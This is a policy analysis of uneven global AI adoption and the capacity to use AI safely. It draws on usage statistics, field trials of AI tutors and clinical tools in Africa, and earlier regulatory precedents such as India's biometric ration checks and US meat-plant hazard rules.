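Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North (roughly, the wealthy industrial countries) used generative AI, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South (roughly, the developing countries). Microsoft released second-quarter figures for 147 economies on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A Thai wire report carried by RYT9 (2026) gives the second-quarter rates as 28.8 percent in the North and 16.2 percent in the South.

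| Period | North | South | Gap in points | South's rate as a share of the North's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft describes a widening divide in generative AI use between North and South. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates has barely changed, and both grew by about 5 percent in the latest quarter. Even in the North, seven in ten working-age people had not used generative AI that quarter.

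Countries differ far more than the two averages suggest. In the second quarter, AI use was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4 percent in Thailand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts many lower-income economies below 10 percent. Misra and colleagues find a correlation of 0.83 between AI use and income per person. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, ranked only 21st in early 2026, at 31.3 percent, behind Spain and Hungary.

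Internet access explains part of the gap. According to Microsoft, 90.1 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing each region's AI rate by its internet rate suggests that about 31 percent of internet users in the North use AI, and 23 percent in the South. If the South had the North's internet rate and 23 percent of its internet users still used AI, its AI rate would be about 21 percent, and the gap would be 6 points instead of 12. The South's rate would probably be lower than that, because people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online. The calculation also mixes figures for different years and age groups.

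The internet figures also affect whether an AI-only channel would do net harm. By the break-even formula for such channels, moving benefits claims entirely online would do net harm in the South if each excluded person lost more than about twice what each user gained. In the North, the loss would have to be more than about nine times the gain.

### What the chatbot companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have data only on their own users. Anthropic's Economic Index reports use of its chatbot, Claude, per 100,000 working-age people. OpenAI ranks countries by consumer ChatGPT messages per person but does not publish the rates. Both measures rise when the same people use a chatbot more, unlike Microsoft's, which counts each user once.

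Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compare all three measures in *The Jagged Global Economy*. They begin with each country's exposure to AI, meaning roughly the share of its working time that AI could save:

national exposure = Σ (workers in occupation × exposure of occupation) / Σ workers

Luxembourg, which has many bankers, has the highest exposure, at 0.37, and Burundi has the lowest, at 0.14. Office and knowledge jobs make up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique, where 73 percent of workers farm. All three companies' figures rise with exposure. An increase of 0.10 in exposure is associated with 19 more points on Microsoft's measure and 12 times as much use of Claude per person. The Claude figure may be so large because people in more exposed countries use AI more heavily as well as in greater numbers, or because Claude appeals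 more to office professionals than other chatbots do.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) finds a similar pattern in 101 countries. Use of Claude has a correlation of 0.86 with how much of a country's work people could hand to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Middle-income countries use Claude at least as much as their mix of jobs would predict, and low-income countries lag less in use than in suitable jobs. If the mix of jobs drives use, much of the gap resembles the Kansas farmers' refusal of hybrid corn, and a grace period would not close it. But Anthropic's own models rated the jobs, which may inflate the correlation. Countries with many office workers also tend to have better schools and internet connections, so the correlation cannot show that jobs are the cause.

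The two companies' data also leave out the use of rival products. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, has 89 percent of the market in China and that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. A safety rule that relied on American developers to warn or screen users would not reach DeepSeek users.

OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data, which covers several companies at once. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites traffic data showing that low-income countries made up less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI sites in March 2024. It also finds that schoolwork accounts for a larger share of AI use in poorer countries. Rules about children and schools may therefore affect more of the existing use in those countries than rules about offices.

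### Power, phones, schools and language

Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access, according to Misra and colleagues. In Microsoft's comparison, 88.9 percent of people in the South have electricity, compared with 98.1 percent in the North, and 48.2 percent have basic digital skills, compared with 70.1 percent in the North. A household counts as having electricity even if the power often fails.

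According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack dependable internet. Most of them could not comply with a law that required schools to keep digital logs of their pupils' AI use. Across the region, almost 90% of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text, so a written warning on an AI tutor would be no use to most of them.

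Phones make up for some of this, but many more people in developing countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone. In low-income countries, many have no phone at all. The World Bank therefore wants AI services to work through ordinary voice calls. An identity check that needs a smartphone camera would exclude people these services could reach.

Data centres are even more concentrated. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the most advanced models. But a clinic can use a model that runs on another continent, so lacking a local data centre delays first use less than lacking a power line does. The lack of a local data centre becomes a problem when the law requires patient records to stay in the country, or when the foreign provider withdraws.

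A few languages dominate AI training data. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* cites evidence that countries whose languages are common in that data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of other countries, though many of them are also rich.

South Korea offers better evidence, because its language stayed the same while the models improved. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. The number of AI users in the country grew by more than 80 percent between October 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with 35 percent worldwide. But the government was also promoting AI in those months, and a craze for turning photographs into Studio Ghibli-style cartoons brought in many first-time users. South Korea already had electricity, phones and schools. A model that speaks a village's language well would probably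 increase AI use less where those are missing.

### Firms and governments

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and its survey shows that use is much more common in the information sector, which includes computing and publishing, than in most others. Even in the country where most of the leading models come from, a rule designed around a software company would therefore apply to very different businesses in most other sectors.

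The World Bank also surveys firms, and its findings seem to contradict each other. Its chapter on what AI can do reports that firms in developing countries have adopted AI so fast that they now match American firms, while its chapter on economic effects concludes that developing countries still lag, only partly because they have fewer jobs suited to AI.

Two surveys can report very different rates of AI use in the same country and both be right, partly because they cover different firms. For example, a country might have 50 large firms, 60 percent of which use AI, and 950 small ones, 10 percent of which do. A survey of the large firms would find 60 percent, and a survey of all 1,000 would find 12.5 percent. A survey of only registered businesses would also leave out the street stalls and family workshops where many people in poor countries work.

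The size of the gap also depends on what counts as using AI. An owner who once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement and a factory that uses AI to schedule its machines may both report using it. The World Bank finds wider gaps for more complex kinds of AI, and wider gaps between small and large firms. Developing countries could therefore match the United States in how many firms use AI at all and still trail far behind in how many have made it part of their operations. Many safety duties, such as testing and record-keeping, matter most for firms that use AI in their operations.

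This may also explain why *The Delegation Divide* finds no unexplained lag in middle-income countries while the World Bank finds one. A worker can use Claude on her own phone whether or not her employer has adopted AI, and the employer's compliance office would not know about it.

Governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on AI that predicts, for decision support, mapping and early warnings, and much less on chatbots. The people these systems flag or overlook never appear in usage data, so the widow in the first section who lost her grain ration would be a non-user in all of these sources. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so.

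### Gaps inside a country

National averages also don't show who within a country uses AI. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares use among people with high and low levels of schooling in 16 European countries. The median gap in generative AI use in 2025 was roughly half the gap in internet use in the year when overall internet use was at a similar level.

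Part of that improvement comes from changes in who makes up the less educated group. After adjusting for changes in the population, the gap shrinks by about 11 points instead of 28, though only seven countries have the data for this adjustment. Newer technologies do not always spread more equally, either. In 12 of 15 countries, the education gap in online banking, measured as a ratio, was larger than the internet's had been. The result is encouraging for Europe, where most people were already online, but a poor guide to places where they are not.

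Murugan and colleagues find that women's work is more exposed to AI than men's in 91 percent of the countries they studied, but they cite research showing that women are less likely to adopt AI at work.

Differences between city and countryside are harder to measure, because Microsoft's rankings cover whole economies. Mozambique's farmers and office workers are counted in one average, although few of the farmers do work that a chatbot could help with. Even a count by district would not show whether users can recognise a wrong answer. Testing that takes field trials.

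### Does early arrival mean equal use?

The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. ChatGPT reached them in months, and within half a year of its launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, more than 1.2 billion people had used AI within three years, which means it spread faster than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone.

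Middle-income countries sent about half of ChatGPT's traffic, and low-income countries sent almost none. Together these countries have about 6.8 billion people, compared with about 1.4 billion in rich countries, so people in rich countries used ChatGPT more than four times as much per head.

Comin and Mestieri found that newer technologies reached poor countries sooner than older ones had, but with a wider gap in use, which gives reason to expect the same of AI. The South's rate of AI use is 56 percent of the North's, which looks close to the 47 percent they found for non-Western countries relative to Western ones. But their figure compares the levels of whole adoption curves, and AI adoption has barely begun, so today's gap may reflect a later start in the South, a lower long-run level of use, or both.

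Microsoft's data for four periods allow a rough test of whether the South is on the same adoption curve as the North but started later. Suppose AI use in the North eventually levels off at 80 percent. If the South were on the same curve, its rate would be rising as a share of the North's. Working back from today's rates, it would have been about 12 percent in the first half of 2025, or 54 percent of the North's. It was actually 13.1 percent, or 57 percent of the North's, and that share has slipped slightly since. A lower curve, with a ceiling of about 45 percent in the South, would keep the share steady at 56 percent, which is closer to what happened.

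If the gap comes from a late start, it would peak at about 16 points and then close, but if it comes from a lower ceiling on adoption, it would grow to 35 points and stay there. The evidence for a lower ceiling is thin because it rests on a difference of a few points in figures that depend on Microsoft's guess about phones. Better models in more languages could also raise the ceiling, as they may have done in South Korea.

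The share of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how much they do with it, even among rich countries. *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic* (Hale, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the use of AI agents is rising in Europe but trails other markets. Yet Microsoft's figures show that several European countries have a larger share of AI users than the United States. A safety rule that depends on experienced users catching an agent's mistakes could therefore fail even in a country with one of the highest adoption rates.

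## Surveys and field trials: who can use AI safely and to good effect

Usage data cannot show who checks AI tools or who benefits from them. Surveys of hospitals and governments give some idea of who checks. Evidence of who benefits has to come from trials, and few have been done. The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

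### Which American hospitals test their models

A 2025 study in the journal Health Affairs, led by the health researcher Nong, found that 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, which estimate such things as an inpatient's risk of getting worse. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent had tested for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. So about 40 percent of all US hospitals used predictive models and had checked their accuracy locally, while about 25 percent used them without that check.

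Hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models were more likely to test their models for accuracy and bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that critical access hospitals (a federal category for small, remote ones), other rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all. The 25-bed hospital that gives up its tool because it cannot afford an assessment would be one of these. The survey cannot show how many rural hospitals went without models because of cost and how many because a model would have done little for them.

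Nong's team thought some hospitals skip testing because of the cost or a lack of technical staff. Others may underestimate the harm, have no financial reason to test, or believe that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. A legal duty to test would persuade hospitals that think testing is optional, but it would not give them money or staff.

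A later survey by ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 percent the year before. Most of these hospitals evaluated at least some of their models, but fewer evaluated most or all of them. A hospital with ten models can therefore count as evaluating its models after checking only one. Three quarters of hospitals also said that several groups shared responsibility for evaluation, which could mean that the review is thorough or that each group leaves the work to another.

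Generative AI is harder to test than AI that predicts risk, because a drafted note has no single correct version, whereas a hospital can compare a predicted risk with what later happened to the patient. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI in their health records in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to start within a year.

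### What governments check

The World Bank asked government digital agencies which safeguards they used for the AI systems they had deployed or were piloting. The list included privacy assessments, performance and security tests, bias checks, formal risk assessments, notices to citizens and public consultation. Governments in lower-income economies generally used fewer of these safeguards.

The World Bank sent the survey to 129 economies, and 57 answered this part. Only 24 of those were low- or lower-middle-income, so one government's answer moves that group's result by about 4 percentage points. An agency with nobody working on AI probably had little reason to reply, so the real gap may be wider. A government could also tick "bias checks" after checking one system once.

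Outside regulators often cannot make up for missing checks. In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries.

### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

The best result from a place with few resources comes from schools. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and Fab AI describe a trial of Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that is meant to lead students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. The trial covered 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 maths classrooms, and the researchers chose half at random to use the tutor. They asked the teachers in those classrooms to use it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, 12 hours in total.

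Students in the tutor classrooms finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, a gain that would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The figure includes every student in those classrooms, even those who hardly used the tutor. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress.

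The estimate is imprecise because the trial had only 48 classrooms and the students in each shared a teacher. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a true effect between about 0.03 and 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, although the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

The tutor raised the average score, but stronger students gained the most, so it probably widened the gap within each class. All 12 schools in the trial could give a class several hours on computers with a teacher in the room, so the trial is weak evidence about the many rural schools in the region that lack reliable power. The higher average also doesn't show how often the tutor misled a student, or whether the teacher noticed.

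### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what a clinical officer types into the medical record and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant with a sign of a heart defect that the officer, Njeri, says she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

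*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study of 39,849 visits, found that officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but their patients did not report significantly better results.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed this with a randomised trial of 9,691 patients. They gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and had 51 others work without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the other patients.

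After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23 percent. The adjustment probably matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw officers without the tool and 90 saw officers with it. The results are compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase, so the trial did not show that patients did better.

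The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because 98 percent of patients had no treatment failure with or without the AI. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a benefit that small, according to epocrates. Agweyu and colleagues' central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The AI cost four cents a patient, so if the benefit is real, each failure avoided would cost $8 in AI fees. A clinic with 6,000 visits a year would pay about $240, far less than even the $4,000 shared assessment in the hypothetical hospital example.

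Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes when the officer had used the tool. But officers who used it did not prescribe antibiotics or malaria drugs more accurately, and they identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts judged 716 of the officers' decisions to be unjustified. In at least 439 cases, an officer wrongly ignored some or all of a sound warning, even assuming that every decision was unjustified where the advice was neutral or unsafe and where the officer fully followed it.

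### Kenyan business owners

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave some of them, chosen at random, a business adviser built on GPT-4.

On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But Otis and colleagues found that owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and carried out.

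Splitting a sample into strong and weak performers makes each estimate less certain, and the estimated gain for strong performers is the less certain of the two. The difference between the groups still matters for safety, because a regulator who looked only at the average effect would conclude that the adviser was harmless. Testing its answers would not reveal the harm either, because it gave similar advice to the owners it helped and the owners it hurt.

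### How a Nigerian tool came to recommend the wrong tests

The World Bank compares AI with a tractor to explain why AI is riskier to move from place to place. A tractor built for a thousand-acre maize farm is obviously the wrong machine for a one-acre plot of cassava, but a poorly matched AI model is harder to spot. A model learns from its training data how common each disease is, what doctors usually do about it and how people describe their symptoms. When those things differ locally, the model gives wrong advice as fluently as right advice. Small differences can matter, as in one study where a leading model's accuracy on Arabic fell from 94 percent to about 65 percent when researchers introduced Egyptian dialect, although newer models may do better.

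The World Bank's example of the Nigerian tool that recommended too many laboratory tests, because it had learned the habits of richer health systems, comes from research at EHA Clinics in Kano. In *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic*, McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues (2024) examined the tool's testing advice in a pilot and asked how far better instructions could improve it. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) then added guidelines to the tool's instructions to discourage excessive testing.

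In the full study that followed, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers saw 660 patients at two clinics and drafted a care plan for each. The AI commented on the plan and the worker could revise it. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests to patients with symptoms of three common conditions, to find out who was actually ill.

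| Condition | Tests ordered by health worker alone | After AI advice | Tests ordered by doctor | Patients who had the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

The AI therefore reduced testing for malaria and increased it for the other two conditions. Overall, the number of tests that doctors considered useless rose by more than a quarter, from a low base of 8 per 100 patients to about 10. The health workers were already testing far too many people for malaria, which is uncommon in Kano's dry season, and the AI brought their malaria testing slightly closer to the doctors' judgement.

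It did worse at choosing whom to test. The 27 anaemia tests it added found one case, and the 15 urine tests it added also found one. The doctors missed most of the anaemia, so more testing was not a mistake in itself. At 50 cents a test, the extra urine tests may have been worth the money.

Habits from rich countries are a plausible cause of the extra tests, but Abaluck and colleagues did not test this. Agweyu and colleagues give a similar warning about models trained mainly on data from rich health systems. The Kano study found some evidence for another cause, that health workers' notes left out information the AI needed. When the researchers gave the AI the doctor's description of the patient instead, its advice on tests moved closer to the doctor's. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan further from the doctor's, so better notes would solve only part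 of the problem.

The health workers could not make up for the bad advice. The AI made nearly four suggestions per patient, and 53 percent of them would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. For laboratory tests, workers followed 48 percent of the suggestions that would have brought the plans closer and 45 percent of those that would have moved them further apart. In one case, the AI's advice was to make sure that a malaria test was positive before treating the patient. The worker removed the test from the plan, although it would have been positive, and kept the drug.

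Even so, after 95 percent of visits they said the tool had helped them give better care. They reported an AI error after only 0.5 percent of visits, though more than half said at the end of the study that the AI had sometimes been wrong. Having to write an explanation for each error may have discouraged them from reporting. A safety rule that relies on users to report faults could have the same problem.

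Abaluck and colleagues also asked senior academic doctors to judge 59 of the cases from the written records. These reviewers found errors in far fewer of the AI-assisted plans, while the doctors who had examined the same patients saw no clear improvement. The academic doctors may have known more about long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure. But a regulator who audits only written records could reach a more favorable conclusion than someone who had met the patients. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that AI models of that generation can modestly improve some aspects of care, but that the benefits look mixed when measured by laboratory tests or the treating doctors' assessments.

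### Scarce experts and unnoticed errors

The case against blocking AI tools is strongest where the alternative is poor. In Kano, doctors found at least one error in 64 percent of the plans that health workers drafted without AI. Agweyu and colleagues note that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital, so better decisions there could save many lives. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, AI tools answered more than 5,000 real questions from Rwandan community health workers, and reviewers generally rated the tools' answers above those of local clinicians.

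That study rated written answers, though, and in Kano the AI looked better on written material than it did to the doctors who had seen the patients. The clearest measured gain so far is in Sierra Leone's classrooms, where a rule that kept the tutor out would have deprived students of about a quarter of a standard deviation in maths. On the trial's evidence, keeping AI Consult out of Penda's clinics would have denied patients a modest benefit at most. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the Kenyan experiments used, so the potential benefit is probably larger now.

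Better models will not necessarily lead people to use AI advice well. Clinical officers in Nairobi ignored valid warnings, health workers in Kano could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones, and struggling business owners put the wrong advice into practice. A rule that requires a person to approve every AI recommendation depends on that person being able to judge it, and this is least likely to hold where the tool stands in for an absent expert.

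The Kano researchers needed eight doctors and a laboratory to find out what the tool was getting wrong. Public health posts in rural Nigeria often have only a community health worker, and *IyàwóBench* (2026) reports fewer than one such worker per 5,000 patients nationally. Losing an AI tool can also cause trouble once people depend on it. The same paper notes that Babylon Health's AI service in Rwanda ended in 2023 when the company collapsed.

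Missed benefits are as hard to notice as errors. A clinic that treats 20 patients a day, 300 days a year, would need more than 16 years to see 100,000 people, so it could not tell from its own records whether its AI tool was helping or harming a few patients in every thousand.

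## Studies of earlier rules that met uneven capacity

Hardly any AI safety rule has been in force long enough to measure its effects. Governments have imposed comparable duties before, on ration shops, meat plants, hospitals and websites, and researchers have studied what happened to the people and firms least able to comply. Such a rule can take money or time to follow, cause some people or firms to drop out or lose access, and make what it regulates safer. These effects are easy to confuse. For example, if the weakest providers leave, average safety rises even when none of the others has improved.

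### Fingerprint checks for subsidised food in Jharkhand

The closest thing to a controlled test of an AI-only channel comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. India's Public Distribution System sells grain very cheaply through local dealers, and some dealers sell part of it on the open market while recording it as handed out. To stop this, Jharkhand gave dealers machines that check a buyer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national identity database. A household could normally collect its ration only if a member had linked an Aadhaar number to the ration card and that member's fingerprint matched.

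Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied a rollout of identity checks across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million recipients. Randomly chosen sub-districts introduced the checks first, so the researchers could compare them with the rest.

The checks alone did not reduce leakage, the gap between the grain the state sent out and the grain people received. The state kept sending each dealer the full amount whatever his machine recorded, so a dealer who had been diverting grain could keep doing so.

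The change, however, raised the average household's cost of collecting a ration, in travel and lost time, by about 17 percent. For the nearly one quarter of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand, the value of what they received fell by 10 percent. Across all households, that loss comes to only about 2 percent, which a comparison of averages could easily miss.

In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send, which it called reconciliation. If a dealer's machine recorded 80 of his 100 sacks as handed out, the state assumed he still had 20 and sent him only 80. Dealers who had already sold their surplus did not have this stock, and some passed the shortage on to their customers. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount of grain households received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between a fifth and a third of the cut in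 grain sent to dealers came out of people's rations.

Jharkhand had also been cancelling ration cards that it believed were fake or duplicated. Muralidharan and colleagues traced a sample of the cancelled cards and found that about nine in ten belonged to real households. They estimated that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

Other economists accept the harm but dispute the evidence of a gain. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a rejoinder to the trial's researchers in Ideas for India, Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi object that summaries of the work wrongly implied that it had experimental evidence that leakage fell. They are right that the random assignment covered only the fingerprint checks. Reconciliation began everywhere at about the same time, so the estimate of its effect compares the months before with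 the months after and could pick up other changes. Drèze also told The Wire that the attempt "basically failed" and caused further denial of rations before the state gave it up.

Muralidharan and his co-authors defend the method in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* and reply that the critics leave most of the findings unchallenged. The fall in supply was large and sudden, so I would not expect a slow trend to explain it. But the reform lasted only a few months, which makes it poor evidence of what a permanent one would achieve. Given more time, dealers might have found new ways to cheat, or customers might have learned to complain.

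Before reconciliation, even households whose fingerprints worked gained nothing from the checks and spent more time collecting their food. Under the break-even formula for an AI-only channel, no level of coverage would have justified the checks at that stage. A benefits office that adds an AI identity check and changes nothing else could make the same mistake. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's separate review of biometric reforms in India puts safeguards against exclusion first among its five recommendations.

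### Hazard plans in American meat plants

In 1996, after hamburgers contaminated with a dangerous strain of E. coli had killed four children, the US Department of Agriculture changed its rules to require each meat and poultry plant to write down its cleaning procedures, test carcasses for E. coli and draw up a hazard plan. To make the plan, a plant works out where contamination could enter, picks the points where it can be controlled and sets a limit for each, such as a maximum chiller temperature. It then decides who will check each limit, what they will do if it isn't met and what records they will keep. The department also set maximum levels of Salmonella for raw products.

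The rule required plants to build new capacity and gave smaller plants more time to do it. Plants with 500 or more employees had to have their hazard plans in place by January 1998, smaller ones by January 1999, and those with fewer than ten employees or under $2.5 million in sales by January 2000.

The rule cost far more than the US Department of Agriculture had expected. The department had forecast $1 billion to $1.2 billion over 20 years, or about $50 million to $60 million a year. Using a national survey of plants, its Economic Research Service estimated $570 million in one-off costs and another $380 million a year. The forecast had covered mainly paperwork and testing, with a small allowance for equipment, and had left out the staff plants hired to stay in compliance.

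The increase came to about a third of a cent for the average pound of beef or poultry, but it could reach 2 or 3 cents for the specialised cuts that small plants sell. A small plant often makes many products in short runs and may need a separate plan and separate records for each. Its owner is often on the floor cutting meat and can see whether the tables are clean, so she learns less from the records than the head of a large company does. In a survey of Texas processors, Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002), in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, found that very small plants had higher compliance costs even after allowing for their lower output.

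The older cleaning duties had fallen more evenly on large and small plants. Using data from before 1996, Ollinger (2003), in *Managing for Safer Food*, estimated that sanitation took about the same share of costs in both. The cost of cleaning probably rises with the amount of meat a plant handles, whereas a written plan is largely a fixed cost, like the assessment in the example of the two hospitals.

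In *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002) compared federally inspected slaughter plants before and during the phase-in to see whether small plants closed.

| Plant size | Plants in 1996 | Exits, 1993–96 | Exits, 1996–2000 | Entries, 1993–96 | Entries, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 609 | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
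| Small | 247 | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large | 64 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Part of the jump among very small plants comes from the second period being longer than the first. If it lasted four years and very small plants had kept leaving at the earlier pace, about 99 of the 609 would have left. The actual number was 121, roughly 22 more. If the second period was nearer three and a half years, the difference is about 33. By the same calculation, small plants with 10 to 500 employees left slightly more slowly than before.

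More very small plants also opened, probably because the economy was booming, and the boom may have kept some struggling plants in business. Some of the exits were not closures, because Muth and colleagues counted any plant that fell below one animal a week as an exit and could not identify plants that had moved from federal to state inspection.

They also estimated which plants were most likely to leave, allowing for age, location and ownership. Very small and small plants were much more likely to leave than large ones, but they were already leaving more often before the rule, so that comparison does not isolate its effect. The follow-up by Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), *Did the pathogen reduction and hazard analysis and critical control points regulation*, is a better test because it covers the years before, during and after the phase-in. Very small and small meat plants were more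 likely to leave during the phase-in than before it, and less likely afterwards. The rule may therefore have hastened some closures that would have happened anyway. Among small poultry plants, the rule seems to have had little effect during the phase-in but may have led to exits later.

Counting plants also misses the products that surviving plants dropped. Muth, Karns and colleagues learned from interviews that many smaller plants stopped making speciality, seasonal and ethnic products because each would have needed its own plan. Some customers may therefore have lost products they wanted.

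### Did the meat become safer?

The department's inspectors tested raw products for Salmonella, and the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2002* compares the results with surveys from before the rule. The table gives the share of samples that tested positive.

| Product | Before the rule | Large plants, 1998–2002 | Small plants, 1998–2002 | Very small plants, 2000–2002 |
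|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 20.0% | 9.6% | 13.6% | 25.0% |
| Pigs | 8.7% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Contamination was lower almost everywhere in the later tests than in the earlier surveys, but the two are not strictly comparable. The surveys gave more weight to plants that produced more, while the tests counted every sample equally and came from different plants each year. The results would also look better if the dirtiest plants had closed. Rates based on small samples also vary widely. The rate for chickens from very small plants fell from 37.2 percent in 2001 to 8.4 percent in 2002, based on a few hundred birds each year.

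In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 650,000 inspection samples from 2000 to 2018. They found that Salmonella contamination fell overall, with changes that varied by product and over time, and concluded that the cause could not be identified from the data.

It is also unclear whether fewer people fell ill. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* reports that critics of a later standard pointed out that Salmonella on chickens had fallen by about 60 percent while the rate of human infection had not changed. The inspection service answered that more illness from other foods could hide a drop in illness from chicken. That is possible, but it means that infection rates cannot confirm the benefit either. The research service's cost-benefit comparison relies on $1.9 billion a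 year in health savings, which assumes the rule prevents a fifth of the illnesses it targets.

### Paying American hospitals to adopt electronic records

Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the federal government paid more than $30 billion to hospitals and doctors who adopted electronic health records and put them to "meaningful use", such as ordering drugs electronically. From 2015 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, cut payments to hospitals that fell short. This is the closest precedent for a duty to use AI, except that the government began paying hospitals several years before it penalized them.

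Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared hospitals that could claim the Act's payments for adopting electronic records with hospitals that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 14.2 points a year during it. Among the others, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The programme seems to have added nearly 8 points a year, if the yearly rise would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

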